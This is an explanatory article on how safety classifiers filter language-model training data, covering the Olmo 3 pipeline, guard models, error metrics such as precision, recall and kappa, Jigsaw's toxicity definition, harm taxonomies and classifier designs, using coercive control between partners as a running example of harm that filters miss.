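# Safety Classifiers for Filtering Training Data: What They Cover and What They Miss

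## What a safety filter does to training text

A language model learns by predicting the next piece of text in its pretraining corpus, a very large collection of writing copied mostly from the public web. Before training starts, developers use training-data filters, which are rules and classifiers, to decide which pages to remove. Many of these filters only remove spam, fragments and pages in the wrong language. Safety filters target material the developer considers harmful, which in practice has mostly meant pornography and toxicity, the field's word for rude, hateful or abusive language.

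Much of that material contains words that a program can look up, but other harmful writing does not. For example, a message in which one partner calmly sets rules about whom the other may see contains no slur or obscenity, yet it can be part of coercive control, a pattern of conduct such as isolation, surveillance and rule-setting that takes away a partner's freedom. Whether a filter catches that message depends on what the filter examines, and most filters in a typical pipeline do not examine meaning.

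### From crawl to training run

Suppose someone posts such messages in a forum thread, with advice on how to do the same, and a crawler copies the thread. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes in unusual detail what would happen to the thread next, because the Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code behind its Olmo models as well as the final weights.

The thread enters as one of 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a non-profit archive of the web. A program strips out the page's code and keeps the text. The program then checks the page's web address against a blocklist of banned words and word fragments, and removes the page if it finds a match. The check doesn't cover the page's text, so a thread on an ordinary forum goes through whatever it contains. This step removed 2.3 billion documents, or 0.9% of the pool, including an unstated amount of spam.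 It is the only removal step in the web pipeline that the team describes as aimed at adult content.

Cruder tests remove most of the discarded text. Length limits removed 40.4% of the pool, limits on symbols 22.1%, and a test for internal repetition 12.5%. A language classifier removed pages that did not look like English, and a few sentence-level rules removed more, leaving 38.7 billion documents. Removing exact and near duplicates reduced that to 9.7 billion. None of these tests measures what the posters in the thread recommend, and a long, grammatical post is the sort of text that passes them.

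Two classifiers then label every surviving page, one with one of 24 topics and the other with a quality score. Both are fastText models, which classify text by its words and short word sequences and need very little compute. The quality classifier's positive training examples are largely explanatory answers and chatbot conversations, so its score measures resemblance to that kind of writing. Some developers' pipelines also include a safety classifier, which scores the text itself for toxicity and removes anything above a threshold. Ettinger and colleagues don't list a safety classifier among their steps for web pages.

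The last stage, mixing, determines how much of each kind of text goes into the training run. The team trained many tiny models on different blends of topics, fitted a regression that predicts benchmark performance from the blend, and picked the blend with the best predicted performance. Within each topic, it discarded the lowest 40% of text by quality score and repeated the best text up to seven times. Of the 9.67 billion web pages that had survived every earlier filter, about a third (3.15 billion) contributed to the training run. Mixing can act as a second filter on "Adult Content", one of the 24 topics, if the chosen blend gives that topic a small share. But the team chose the blend for its predicted performance on mathematics, code and question answering, and did not consider harm.

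### Filters, guard models and post-training

A training-data filter removes text before the model is trained. A guard model is a classifier that works after release, checking users' prompts and the model's replies and blocking or flagging some of them. François, Péran and colleagues (2025), in *A Different Approach to AI Safety*, note that most closed models come with content safety filters on input and output, which developers who build on open models often lack. An operator can switch off a guard model without changing the underlying model, but nobody can undo a training-data filter this way because the model never learned from the removed text.

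Post-training lies between the two. It turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant that follows instructions and declines some requests. The Reflection Team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes this process for an open-weight model from the company Reflection. The team gave one model its written safety policy and had it reason through harmful and harmless requests. A second model judged the answers and discarded the bad ones, and another rewrote the good ones so that they no longer recited the policy. The team then trained Beam's safety teacher, a separate copy of the model that specialised in safe behaviour, on the results without showing it the policy, and followed this with reinforcement learning on refusals. The finished Beam declined or redirected 88.9% of harmful requests in the company's conversational test and answered 81.5% of harmless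 ones. Those figures measure the behaviour of the whole model, so they can't be used to tell how much the filtering of its corpus contributed.

One classifier can serve as both filter and guard because it does the same computation in either role, taking in text and producing a score or category that someone acts on. A developer who already has a good guard therefore has reason to run it over the training corpus too. Developers already commonly reuse older tools this way. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026), a survey of model documentation, lists Perspective API among the classifiers that developers commonly use to filter training data, though Google's Jigsaw unit built it to score toxicity for moderating online comments.

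Computing cost is one obstacle, because a guard handles one exchange at a time while a filter has to process billions of pages. For topic labels, Ettinger and colleagues replaced a classifier of 140 million parameters, already tiny by current standards, with a fastText model to make the job affordable. Their collection of academic PDFs was much smaller, at about 156 million documents, so they could afford a more elaborate filter. A language model with 12 billion parameters read the first page of each document for personal data, a smaller one classified the type of document, and rules combined the two results. The document type matters because a name next to an employer is fine in a conference paper but is a reason to remove a bank statement. The filter removed 4.9% of the collection. A training-data filter can therefore take context into account when the developer is willing to pay for it,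 though personal data is a much better defined target than coercion.

The other obstacle is the form of the text. Guard models are designed for conversations between a user and an assistant, and forum threads and short stories don't have that format. A guard's score on chat dialogues is therefore indirect evidence of how well it would filter web pages.

### What developers say about their filters

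The Olmo 3 report is unusually detailed. Stranisci and Hardmeier surveyed 55 technical reports on English language models and sorted the filtering methods they found into eight families, with a separate group for reports that mention no filtering for harm.

Only two of the eight test the text itself for harmful language by a stated method. Word lists flag text that contains a listed term, and their best-known use is in C4, the web corpus behind Google's T5 model. Toxicity classifiers instead assign the text a learned score, as in Dolma, the corpus for the first Olmo models. Address lists, used for the Falcon models, filter text by its source. Quality classifiers score text by its resemblance to approved writing. The one for GPT-3 gave higher scores to pages similar to Wikipedia, to books and to pages that Reddit users had recommended.

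Three more families choose sources instead of removing text. BERT's developers took Wikipedia and a collection of books as they were. Others seed a corpus from pages that people have already endorsed, for instance links on Reddit with at least three upvotes. Human selection can also be more deliberate. For the BLOOM model, organisers held hackathons at which members of language-technology communities drew up a list of sites worth crawling. (The survey's category also covers crowd-workers who wrote prompts for Google's LaMDA, which is closer to labelling than to filtering.)

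The eighth family, "safety policy", is hardly a method. The Gemini report says that its developers "perform safety filtering to remove harmful content based on our policies", but doesn't explain what the policies forbid or how the content is removed. Llama 3 also falls in this group, but for a different reason. Stranisci and Hardmeier report that its developers detected toxic text, left it in the data, and used the labels at a later step.

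Ten entries in the survey's table mention no filtering for harm, including DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and Amazon's Nova. Two of the ten, Alpaca and Zephyr, are adaptations of other developers' models and had no pretraining corpus of their own to filter, so the count slightly overstates how often developers leave such filtering unmentioned.

The survey's main historical finding is that developers now disclose less about their filtering. According to the survey, the developers of early models such as BERT did not consider harmful content, a second generation filtered for it and published the details, and recent developers mostly keep both scripts and results private and focus on post-training. The dating is a bit loose, since the survey attributes the second generation to a critical paper from 2021 but gives C4, from 2020, as its example. It also infers the trend from a table of models without counting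 disclosures year by year. Still, the texts it quotes support the trend. The Gemma report describes its filtering in a couple of sentences about "heuristics and model-based classifiers", and on that basis the table lists Gemma under both word lists and toxicity classifiers. The choice of method is worth disclosing because different filters pick out different material, as the survey's test of seven filters on samples of web text showed.

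The Beam report, from November 2026, devotes a single paragraph to safety filtering of the corpus. Reflection removed "not safe for work" content, meaning sexual and other explicit material, and removed or redacted personal data. The paragraph doesn't name a classifier or give a threshold, the amount removed, or an error rate. An appendix lists signals that the team computed for every web page. Two look relevant, a count of blocked words and phrases and the page's category in UT1, a public blocklist of web addresses, but the report doesn't say whether either was used to decide what to remove. It does say that future filtering will include detection tailored to individual harms, which suggests that Beam's corpus was filtered without it.

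The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives no precision or recall for the filter that is supposed to keep out harmful text. It does give both for a detector that finds pages on which the text-recognition software got stuck in a loop, with a precision of 89.5% and a recall of 92.0%, so the team knows how to measure a filter and had the means to do it.

### Measuring a filter's errors

Those two measures, and two others common in this field, come from comparing a filter's verdicts with reference labels, usually from people or a stronger model. The counts below are invented and describe 10,000 pages, of which 100 are harmful.

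| | Harmful pages | Harmless pages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter removes | 60 | 30 | 90 |
| Filter keeps | 40 | 9,870 | 9,910 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Precision is the share of flagged pages that are harmful, here 60 out of 90, or 0.67. Recall is the share of harmful pages that the filter flags, here 60 out of 100, or 0.60. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0.63. The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two inputs, so a filter cannot have a high F1 if either its precision or its recall is low.

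Plain accuracy would be misleading here. The filter agrees with the labels on 99.3% of pages, but a filter that removed nothing would agree on 99.0%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement that two raters would reach by chance if each kept to their own overall rate of flagging, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.9930 − 0.9812) / (1 − 0.9812) ≈ 0.63

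A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers use it to compare two human labellers or a person and a machine. Reflection reports a kappa of 0.82 for the language model that judged the quality of web pages for Beam, measured on a small set of pages chosen to be tricky. This figure also concerns quality rather than safety.

Precision depends heavily on how common harm is in the test set. The same invented filter's precision would rise from 0.67 to above 0.99 on a test set that is half harmful, as a benchmark might be. Precision on a balanced benchmark is therefore a poor guide to what the filter would do to a crawl in which harmful pages are rare. One remedy, which Reflection used for its loop detector, is to collect extra examples of the rare case so that there are enough to measure, then weight every example back to its true frequency in the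 corpus.

Ettinger and colleagues tested their topic classifier on 20,000 held-out documents. The "Adult Content" label had a precision of 0.894, the highest of the 24 topics, and a recall of 0.575, the second lowest. About nine in ten of the pages the classifier labeled as adult content were labeled correctly, but it put more than four in ten adult content pages under other topics. Although this is a topic label and not a safety filter, a developer who used it as one would remove few innocent pages and leave much of the adult content in the training data.

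A filter can mistakenly remove harmless text or keep harmful text. Error rates that look minor as percentages can affect millions of pages. Applied to a pool the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion pages, with the same invented share of harm, the filter in the table would delete about 29 million harmless pages and keep about 39 million harmful ones. The deletions are harder to notice because nobody reads the deleted pages. If they include most of what survivors of abuse have written about it, the model has less to learn from on that subject, and no guard model can restore the knowledge. Developers can later use post-training and guards to deal with the harmful pages that remain, but the pipeline can also make this second error worse. A fluent, well-organised guide to controlling a partner may score highly for quality, and a corpus built like Olmo 3's can include its highest-scoring pages up to seven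 times.

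## How harm is defined and labelled

A safety classifier learns from examples labelled by people or other models. Suppose a labeller has to mark comments as rude or not, and one is a message from a man calmly asking his partner to check with him before she sees her sister. The message isn't rude, so the labeller marks it as non-toxic. It then enters the training data as an example of harmless text, and the developers unintentionally train the classifier to give similar messages lower scores.

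Filters can also miss whole categories of harm that their labels don't cover. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four training-data filters and three guard models over sentences from Common Crawl. The filters look for slurs, sexual vocabulary and toxic language. From a sample of 257,210 sentences that all four filters had passed, each guard model judged between 3,921 and 10,800 unsafe. Of the verdicts from Meta's Llama Guard 3, 68.6% concerned intellectual property or privacy. The filters weren't built to detect either, and they couldn't have learned about privacy from labels for rudeness. A guard's verdict doesn't prove harm, and the study's two human annotators would have kept most of what the guards flagged. Another guard, MD-Judge, flagged 2,948 of the passed sentences under a heading that covers toxicity, stereotypes and adult content,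 so the filters probably also missed some text of the kind they were meant to catch.

### The definition behind the Jigsaw data

Many toxicity filters are based on the definition Jigsaw wrote for Perspective API. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of the conversation. This definition suits a newspaper's comment section, where moderators worry that readers will stop taking part, but it can miss coercive control. A controlling message can be polite, even affectionate, and is often meant to stop the other person from leaving.

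Jigsaw's Perspective API publicly defines a toxic comment as one that is both rude and likely to drive someone away. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a review of 241 papers that use or study the tool, cites an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds made them spend less time there, the opposite of what the definition would suggest. The review also found that Jigsaw's instructions allowed annotators to label a comment toxic if it met either condition. The classifier therefore learned from a broader class of comments than the definition describes, which can include swearing that would drive nobody away.

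Jigsaw released labelled comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages and from Civil Comments, a collection of about two million reader comments on news articles. The entry *civil comments* in TensorFlow's dataset catalogue lists seven basic labels: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack and sexually explicit. The original annotators saw each comment without the one it replied to. This matters little for labelling an obscenity, but a reader can't tell whether a sentence like "I thought we agreed you wouldn't" is a threat without knowing what came before.

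Some developers scored their text with Perspective and removed what scored high. Hartmann and colleagues count 29 papers that used Perspective to filter training data. Other developers trained their own classifiers on the released comments. Stranisci and colleagues note that Dolma's fastText filter was trained on Jigsaw data. Detoxify, the most widely used open alternative to Perspective, was also trained on Jigsaw data, and its developers warn that it scores profanity as toxic regardless of the author's tone or intent.

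Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* sets 31 December 2026 as Perspective's last day and offers no direct help with moving to another tool. Filters trained on the released comments don't depend on the service, so Perspective's definition will remain in use after it closes. Nobody will be able to reproduce Perspective's own scores, though, and this was already hard because Jigsaw retrained the model without announcing every update. Hartmann and colleagues report that when researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a well-known set of sentence openings for testing language models, with a later version of the tool, the number of prompts labelled toxic fell by 49%. Two corpora filtered at the same threshold in different years may therefore have lost quite different text.

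### Five sets of categories

Newer classifiers use a harm taxonomy, a list of defined harm categories, and most of these taxonomies are much broader than toxicity. Meta's guard model, *Llama Guard 3 8B*, has 14 categories. *SALAD-Bench* (2024), a safety benchmark, comes with the guard model MD-Judge and a taxonomy of six domains, 16 tasks and 66 categories (65 according to the caption of its table). The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a family of Alibaba guard models with nine categories. *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025) presents a five-category taxonomy for web pages and a training-data filter built around it.

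| Source of the labels | Role | Categories | Nearest entry to control or manipulation by a partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw comment data | Training examples for toxicity filters | 7: toxicity, severe toxicity, obscenity, threat, insult, identity attack, sexually explicit | Threat |
| Mendu and colleagues | Training-data filter | 5: hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities, self-inflicted harm | Targeted harassment campaigns; making non-consensual acts seem normal |
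| Llama Guard 3 | Guard model | 14: violent crimes, non-violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, defamation, specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, indiscriminate weapons, hate, suicide and self-harm, sexual content, elections, code interpreter abuse | Threats and intimidation; sexual harassment |
| MD-Judge | Guard model | 66, in six domains: representation and toxicity, misinformation, information and safety, malicious use, human autonomy and integrity, socioeconomic harms | Psychological manipulations |
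| Qwen3Guard | Guard model | 9: violence, non-violent illegal acts, sexual content, personal information, suicide and self-harm, unethical acts, politically sensitive topics, copyright, jailbreaks (user prompts only) | Harassment, insults and threats, under unethical acts |

None of the five has a category for controlling or manipulative conduct between partners. MD-Judge's taxonomy comes closest. Its "psychological manipulations" category belongs to a task called persuasion and manipulation, which covers exploiting a person's trust or pressuring someone into unwanted acts. That would fit a good deal of coercive control. But the benchmark has roughly 21,300 questions, most of them written by a fine-tuned GPT-3.5, and only 252 are in this category. The model was instructed to ask about the methods and tools used in each category and to leave out questions about causes. A typical result would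 be a request for advice on manipulating someone. A classifier can learn to recognise such requests and still fail to recognise a manipulative message. The taxonomy also has a category for illegitimate surveillance, but places it under influence operations, next to campaign materials and the manipulation of public opinion. This suggests that the category is meant for surveillance by governments and campaigns more than for a husband reading his wife's phone.

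Meta bases several of Llama Guard 3's categories on crime. They cover responses that "enable, encourage, or endorse" violent, non-violent or sex-related crimes, with threats, intimidation and sexual harassment among the examples. A guide to intimidating a partner could fall under them. A rule about whom the partner may see is harder to place, because on its own it is neither a crime nor an encouragement to commit one. The categories are also written for an assistant's replies rather than for other text, such as forum threads.

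Qwen3Guard's "unethical acts" category ends with a catch-all for other legal but unethical behaviour, which, read generously, includes coercive control. Whether the guard labels coercive control this way depends on its training examples. The Qwen Team generated prompts for each category partly from lists of keywords, such as "TNT" for explosives, but few keywords are specific to controlling language. To keep the guard from relying on surface wording, the team also paired harmful prompts with harmless ones of similar structure, such as a question about making a bomb and one about making a cake. Pairing controlling messages with caring ones in nearly the same words could in principle help the guard recognise coercive control too.

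Crowdworkers can label subtler conduct than insults. For *Six Attributes of Unhealthy Conversations* (2020), they judged whether each of about 44,000 comments was hostile, antagonistic, dismissive, condescending, sarcastic or unfairly generalising, and whether it had a place in a healthy conversation. Condescension is closer to the tone of a controlling partner than any of the Jigsaw labels. But it is a property of a single comment, and the corpus has no label for coercive control, a relational harm that lies in how one person treats another over time.

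Differences between taxonomies also affect the scores that developers report. Besides "safe" and "unsafe", Qwen3Guard has a "controversial" label for text whose harmfulness depends on context or policy. An operator can count such text as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). On Aegis, a benchmark of user prompts, the largest version has an F1 of 91.4% in strict mode and 76.0% in loose mode. On ToxicChat, another benchmark, the order reverses, with 68.9% in strict mode and 82.8% in loose mode. Because the guard is the same in all four cases, these gaps of about 14 or 15 points come from differences in what each benchmark's makers counted as unsafe. Meta likewise expects guard models in general to do better on test data whose policy matches their own. A high F1 therefore partly reflects agreement between the guard's developers and the benchmark's makers about what counts as harmful.

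### Building a filter for web pages

Mendu and colleagues at Microsoft wanted a filter for whole web pages that could tell discussion of a harm from promotion of it. For each of five harms, they classify a page as safe, topical or toxic. A safe page has nothing to do with the harm. A topical page discusses it without promoting it, as clinical guidelines on eating disorders do, and a toxic page promotes or enacts it, as pro-anorexia communities do. A blocklist can't separate topical from toxic pages because they contain the same words. Removing both would discard a lot of topical text. By the team's own machine labels, 10.6% of pages in FineWeb, a widely used web corpus, were topical and 3.9% were toxic.

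To build the reference labels, the team started with a million random pages from Common Crawl. They used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, with a deliberately over-inclusive prompt to pick out about 50,000 pages that might involve one of the harms. They then sampled from these across topics and added some unrelated pages, for a total of 491. Two in-house experts, each with more than five years' experience of assessing such content, labelled every page independently, then discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines.

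The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77. Alpha compares how much labellers disagree with how much they would disagree if labels were handed out at random in the same overall proportions:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Krippendorff's alpha is read much like Cohen's kappa, a related measure, but it also works with more than two labellers and with missing labels. An alpha of 0.77 means the experts disagreed 23% as much as chance would predict. Klaus Krippendorff's rule of thumb is to draw firm conclusions only at 0.80 or above and tentative ones from 0.667, so 0.77 is decent for a task this subjective. The team doesn't state whether it measured alpha before or after the experts' discussions.

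The way the team chose the 491 pages limits what they can test. A harmful page could enter the set only if GPT-4o had picked it as a candidate or if it was accidentally included among the unrelated pages. The team tested the over-inclusive prompt on about 200 harmful pages and it caught them all, but they had found those pages by searching for topics in the taxonomy. A calm guide to isolating a partner might never have become a candidate, and neither the alpha nor any later score would show that it was missing.

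Once it had these labels, the team wrote a second, more precise prompt for GPT-4o, with worked examples and an instruction to reason step by step. On toxic pages it had a precision of 0.87, a recall of 0.79 and an F1 of 0.83. Perspective API had an F1 of 0.63 on the same set, mostly because its recall was only 0.51. Since Perspective takes short texts, the team cut each page into pieces of 500 characters and used the highest score, which is reasonable but not what Jigsaw designed it for. The comparison also favours the prompt, because the expert labels follow the taxonomy in the prompt and Perspective's training labels do not. The team had also refined the prompt to do well on this evaluation set, so 0.83 may be somewhat optimistic, although the team mentions held-out development pages as well.

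The prompt's performance also depends on the model. Its F1 was 0.64 with Gemini 2 Flash and 0.35 with Gemma 2 27B. Scores for single harms are based on few pages. The set has only 12 toxic pages about self-inflicted harm, so one more miss could noticeably lower the prompt's recall of 0.83 for that harm.

News reports caused many of the errors on hate and violence, where the prompt's F1 was only 0.67. An article reporting that a politician called migrants vermin contains the same hateful sentence as a post by someone who means it. The article is topical under the guidelines because its author neither justifies nor promotes the hate. To label it correctly, a classifier has to identify who is speaking and whether the author agrees, which the hateful words alone don't show. A survivor's account that quotes an abusive partner's messages poses the same problem.

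Running GPT-4o over an entire corpus would cost too much, so the team used its labels to train a smaller model, HarmFormer. GPT-4o labelled three million pages, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. The team selected 258,000 of these, leaving out most of the safe pages so that the harmful classes were better represented. The sizes given for the training, development and test sets add up to 281,000, so one of the figures must be wrong. HarmFormer has 149 million parameters, reads up to 1,024 tokens (roughly 750 words) and classifies the text as safe, topical or toxic for each harm. On toxic pages it had a precision of 0.88, a recall of 0.81 and an F1 of 0.85.

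HarmFormer's score of 0.85 can't be compared with the prompt's 0.83 because they were measured against different reference labels. Experts supplied the labels for the prompt's test, while GPT-4o, using the prompt, supplied those for HarmFormer's. HarmFormer's score therefore measures how closely it reproduces GPT-4o's labels, including the mistakes. If GPT-4o had wrongly labelled a news report toxic and HarmFormer had correctly labelled it topical, the test would count that as an error by HarmFormer. Most of HarmFormer's false positives were news reports, and the team attributes this partly to GPT-4o's own errors on such pages. HarmFormer's performance varied a lot by harm, with an F1 of 0.91 on sexual content and 0.51 on hate and violence.

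The team doesn't report HarmFormer's score on the 491 expert-labelled pages, so how well it agrees with people on web pages is unknown. GPT-4o found 79% of the pages the experts labelled toxic, and HarmFormer found 81% of the pages GPT-4o labelled toxic. If their errors were unrelated, a rough estimate is that HarmFormer would find about 64% of the experts' toxic pages, plus some that GPT-4o missed. The only published test against outside labels uses OpenAI's moderation dataset, which consists of short texts about sex, hate, violence and self-harm. HarmFormer's F1 there was 0.73, compared with 0.80 for the prompt, 0.66 for Perspective and at most 0.70 for Llama Guard 3. Some of the drop from 0.85 may come from the shorter texts, but 0.73 is still the better guide to how well HarmFormer agrees with anyone other than GPT-4o.

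A large language model can also apply a taxonomy more loosely than its categories suggest. One snippet in the team's test material advises texting a man a photo of a fake positive pregnancy test, with a copy to his girlfriend. GPT-4o labelled it toxic, although none of the five harms clearly covers it. The label presumably reflects a general concept of cruelty that the model had before it was given the taxonomy. A filter trained on such labels may therefore catch some manipulation that its developers never listed. However, one snippet is weak evidence, and developers can't measure a filter's recall on a category they haven't defined.

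### Whose judgement the labels record

HarmFormer's labels derive, through GPT-4o, from the judgement of two people at one company. Other people might well have labelled the pages differently. In 2019 Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators of several Twitter datasets marked tweets in African American English as offensive more often than other tweets, and that classifiers trained on those labels reproduced the difference. Annotators marked fewer of these tweets as offensive when the researchers told them the tweet's dialect or its author's likely race.

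Kumar, Kelley and colleagues later looked at annotators' own lives in *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, surveying 17,280 people about comments from Reddit, Twitter and 4chan. LGBTQ+ people, young adults and people who had experienced harassment were more likely than others to call a randomly chosen comment toxic. The survey was about toxic comments, so it doesn't show who would recognise coercive control, but it seems plausible that someone who has lived with a controlling partner would notice things in a message that other annotators miss.

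A majority vote would then discard what that person noticed. In the multilingual part of Jigsaw's Wikipedia data, according to TensorFlow, a comment's label depends on whether most annotators rated it toxic. Suppose one person in five would recognise a certain message as controlling, and ten people drawn at random label it. The chance that six or more flag it is below 1%, so the message would almost always be labelled harmless.

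In *A Study Towards Contextual Understanding of Toxicity in Online Conversations*, annotators judged a higher share of comments toxic when they could see the surrounding context, and the balance of toxic and non-toxic labels varied with their gender, age and politics. Labels for comments shown without context, like those in Civil Comments, may therefore understate harm that depends on earlier messages.

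Developers can reduce disagreement by giving annotators a detailed rule and training them to apply it, as Mendu and colleagues did. Stranisci and colleagues instead asked two linguistics students whether they would remove each of 500 sentences, and what harm could come from keeping or removing it. The students agreed on 85% of the sentences, but Cohen's kappa was only 0.46 because both wanted to keep most sentences and would have agreed on about 72% by chance. The sample also contained extra cases on which the filters and guards had disagreed. These differences in set-up must explain some of the gap between 0.46 and the experts' 0.77, and the two statistics aren't quite the same. High agreement shows that annotators applied the same rule, but not whether the people affected by the filter would accept it. For Perspective, nobody outside Jigsaw can investigate that question because, as Hartmann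 and colleagues point out, the company never documented who its annotators were.

Hartmann and colleagues want classifiers to give a score that reflects how far people agree about a text. Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label also records disagreement, but between models rather than people. The Qwen Team split its training data in two and trained a pair of models on each half, one with extra safe examples and one with extra unsafe ones. Each pair then labelled the other half, and the team marked a text as controversial where the two labels conflicted. A text that people disagree about would still be labelled "safe" if both models labelled it safe.

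## How the classifiers work and where the cut-off is set

A training-data filter can score text in many ways, from counting listed words to having a large language model judge it, and developers choose partly by how much computing each method needs. At a hundredth of a second per page, scoring a pool the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion pages would take one processor about three years.

### Word lists

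The C4 filter checks each word on a page against a blocklist and removes the whole page if it finds a single match. This takes almost no computing, and anyone can check why a page is missing. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, trace the list to a search engine, which used it to keep certain words out of autocompleted queries. It contains "sex" and "porn" as well as slurs. An overly broad list does little harm in a search box, since the user can still type the word, but in C4 it removes every page that contains a listed word.

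*Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration* (Ngo, Raterink and colleagues, 2021) gives examples of sentences containing words from common blocklists. One reports that a man called a woman a "terrorist" when they first met. Another describes the use of violence and intimidation to force a political ultimatum. In a third, the writer wishes rape on people awaiting trial. A word list treats all three alike, but it would let through the message from the man who wants his partner to check with him before she sees her sister.

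A filter can instead measure how much of a page consists of listed words. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, did this for ELMOD, a small German and English model designed to run on phones. They used the German and English versions of the list behind C4's filter and removed a page if more than 0.5% of its words were on it. They chose a ratio to keep pages with only an isolated profanity. A 2,000-word article can contain ten listed words and stay. But on a page of fewer than 200 words, one listed word exceeds the limit, so the rule is as strict as C4's for short forum posts. In one Common Crawl snapshot, this step removed 33,421 (0.9%) of the 3.68 million German pages that had reached it.

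### A linear classifier over words and fragments

fastText, which Olmo 3's developers used for topics and quality, learns from labelled examples how strongly each word points to a class. Joulin, Grave and colleagues (2016), in *Bag of Tricks for Efficient Text Classification*, describe the computation:

1. Split the text into words and, usually, pairs of neighbouring words. Developers can add fragments of words, so that a misspelled insult still shares some features with the correct spelling.
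2. Look up a vector, a short list of numbers, for each of these features.
3. Average the vectors.
4. Multiply the average by a matrix of weights and convert the result into a probability for each class.

The vectors look more complicated than they are. *Analysis and Optimization of fastText Linear Text Classifier* (2017) contains a proof that a classifier with N classes needs only N numbers per feature. With two classes, harmful and harmless, only the difference between the two numbers matters. Each feature then has a single weight w, and for a text with n features

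P(harmful) = σ((w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) / n)

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1.

An insult therefore adds the same weight whether the writer is using it or reporting it. Word pairs help a little, since "kill you" can have a different weight from "kill time", but they can't show who is speaking. In the message about the sister, nearly every word is common in harmless comments, so the average will be low.

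This simplicity makes fastText very fast. Joulin and colleagues trained it on more than a billion words in under ten minutes on an ordinary multicore processor. Its accuracy was close to that of the neural networks of the time on standard tests such as sorting reviews into positive and negative. But individual words reveal a lot about whether a review is positive, so these results are little evidence of how well fastText detects harm that depends on context.

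In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) trained two fastText classifiers on Jigsaw's labelled comments. The "hate" classifier learned from comments with any of the harm labels, except those labelled only as obscene. The "NSFW" classifier learned from comments labelled obscene. The team cautions that it detects toxic comments that mention sexual or obscene topics, not sexual content in general. The filter scores each sentence on a page separately and deletes only those above the threshold. Scoring by sentence makes sense for fastText because it averages over words, and a single insult would barely change the average of a thousand. But if a survivor's account quotes an abusive partner, the filter may delete the quotations and leave gaps in the account.

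### A document embedding and a small neural network

The next design uses a pretrained transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models. The transformer turns the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text as a whole, and a much smaller network converts the embedding into a score. Because a transformer uses the surrounding words to represent each word, the embedding can in principle reflect the difference between insulting someone and reporting an insult, but whether the score does too depends on the training labels.

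The Swiss open model Apertus has a filter of this kind. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Democratizing Open and Compliant LLMs for Global Language Environments*, computed embeddings with XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual transformer, and trained a separate two-layer network for each of nine languages. Most of their labels came from a dataset that rates text for "violence and abuse" and for four kinds of bias (by race or origin, gender or sexuality, religion, and ability). Positive examples were scarce, so the team labelled any text with a total score above zero as toxic, which put a trace of bias in the same class as a violent threat. The team discarded non-toxic examples until each class made up half of the training set. It then scored the corpus and removed the highest-scoring 5% of documents in each language.

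The Apertus team didn't apply the toxicity classifier to code, mathematics, or two English web collections, FineWeb-Edu and DCLM-Edu, which other developers had already selected for educational value. The team trained the larger Apertus model on 15 trillion tokens, and FineWeb-Edu supplied the English web text for the first 5 trillion, so the classifier had no effect on that text. Selecting text by educational score may well exclude most abuse, although the score doesn't measure harm.

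Computing an embedding takes far more computing power than looking up fastText's weights. The small network on top adds very little to that, so several classifiers can share one embedding. A developer can also retrain the whole transformer for the task instead of only a small network, but this makes training more computationally demanding. The toxicity classifier in *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024), a guide to building pretraining corpora, is DeBERTaV3, a transformer retrained on 320,000 Jigsaw examples. Its developers wanted it to match Perspective API, and tested it by correlating the two sets of scores on 50,000 Common Crawl documents.

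### Imitating a large model

Developers can also have a large language model score a sample of pages and train a small model to predict the scores, as Mendu and colleagues did for HarmFormer.

In *Building High-Quality Datasets for Portuguese LLMs*, Almeida, Nogueira and Pedrini (2025) trained a toxicity classifier for ClassiCC-PT, a Portuguese corpus of 116 million documents. GPT-4o first rated about 200,000 documents for toxicity on a scale from 0 to 5, following a written guideline. The team used 180,000 of them to train a linear model on embeddings from BERTimbau, a Portuguese transformer, and the other 20,000 to test it. The linear model then scored every document in the corpus. The team published these scores with the documents so that users can choose their own cut-off.

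With a cut-off of 3, the toxicity classifier had an F1 of 0.78, measured against GPT-4o's ratings. The team's classifier for educational content had an F1 of 0.77 when it only had to place a document on the correct side of the cut-off, but 0.43 when it had to reproduce the exact score. If the toxicity classifier is similar, it would be least reliable for documents near the cut-off, and moving the cut-off would mean relying on fine distinctions that the small model often gets wrong. Each language may also need its own labels, because an existing English classifier for educational content had an F1 of only 0.48 on the Portuguese documents.

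ELMOD's developers also used this design, but to score quality. A 24-billion-parameter model rated 1.4 million documents for educational value, and a small model trained on those ratings scored the entire corpus. For harmful language, they relied on the word list and a blocklist of web addresses. They were already computing an embedding for each page, so adding a harm score would mainly have required a second set of labels.

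### Sentences, chunks, documents and tokens

The same classifier can give different results depending on how much text it is applied to at a time. C4 removes a whole page if it contains any word on its list. Stranisci and Hardmeier tested that list on single sentences, so their removal rates are lower than C4's page-level rule would have produced.

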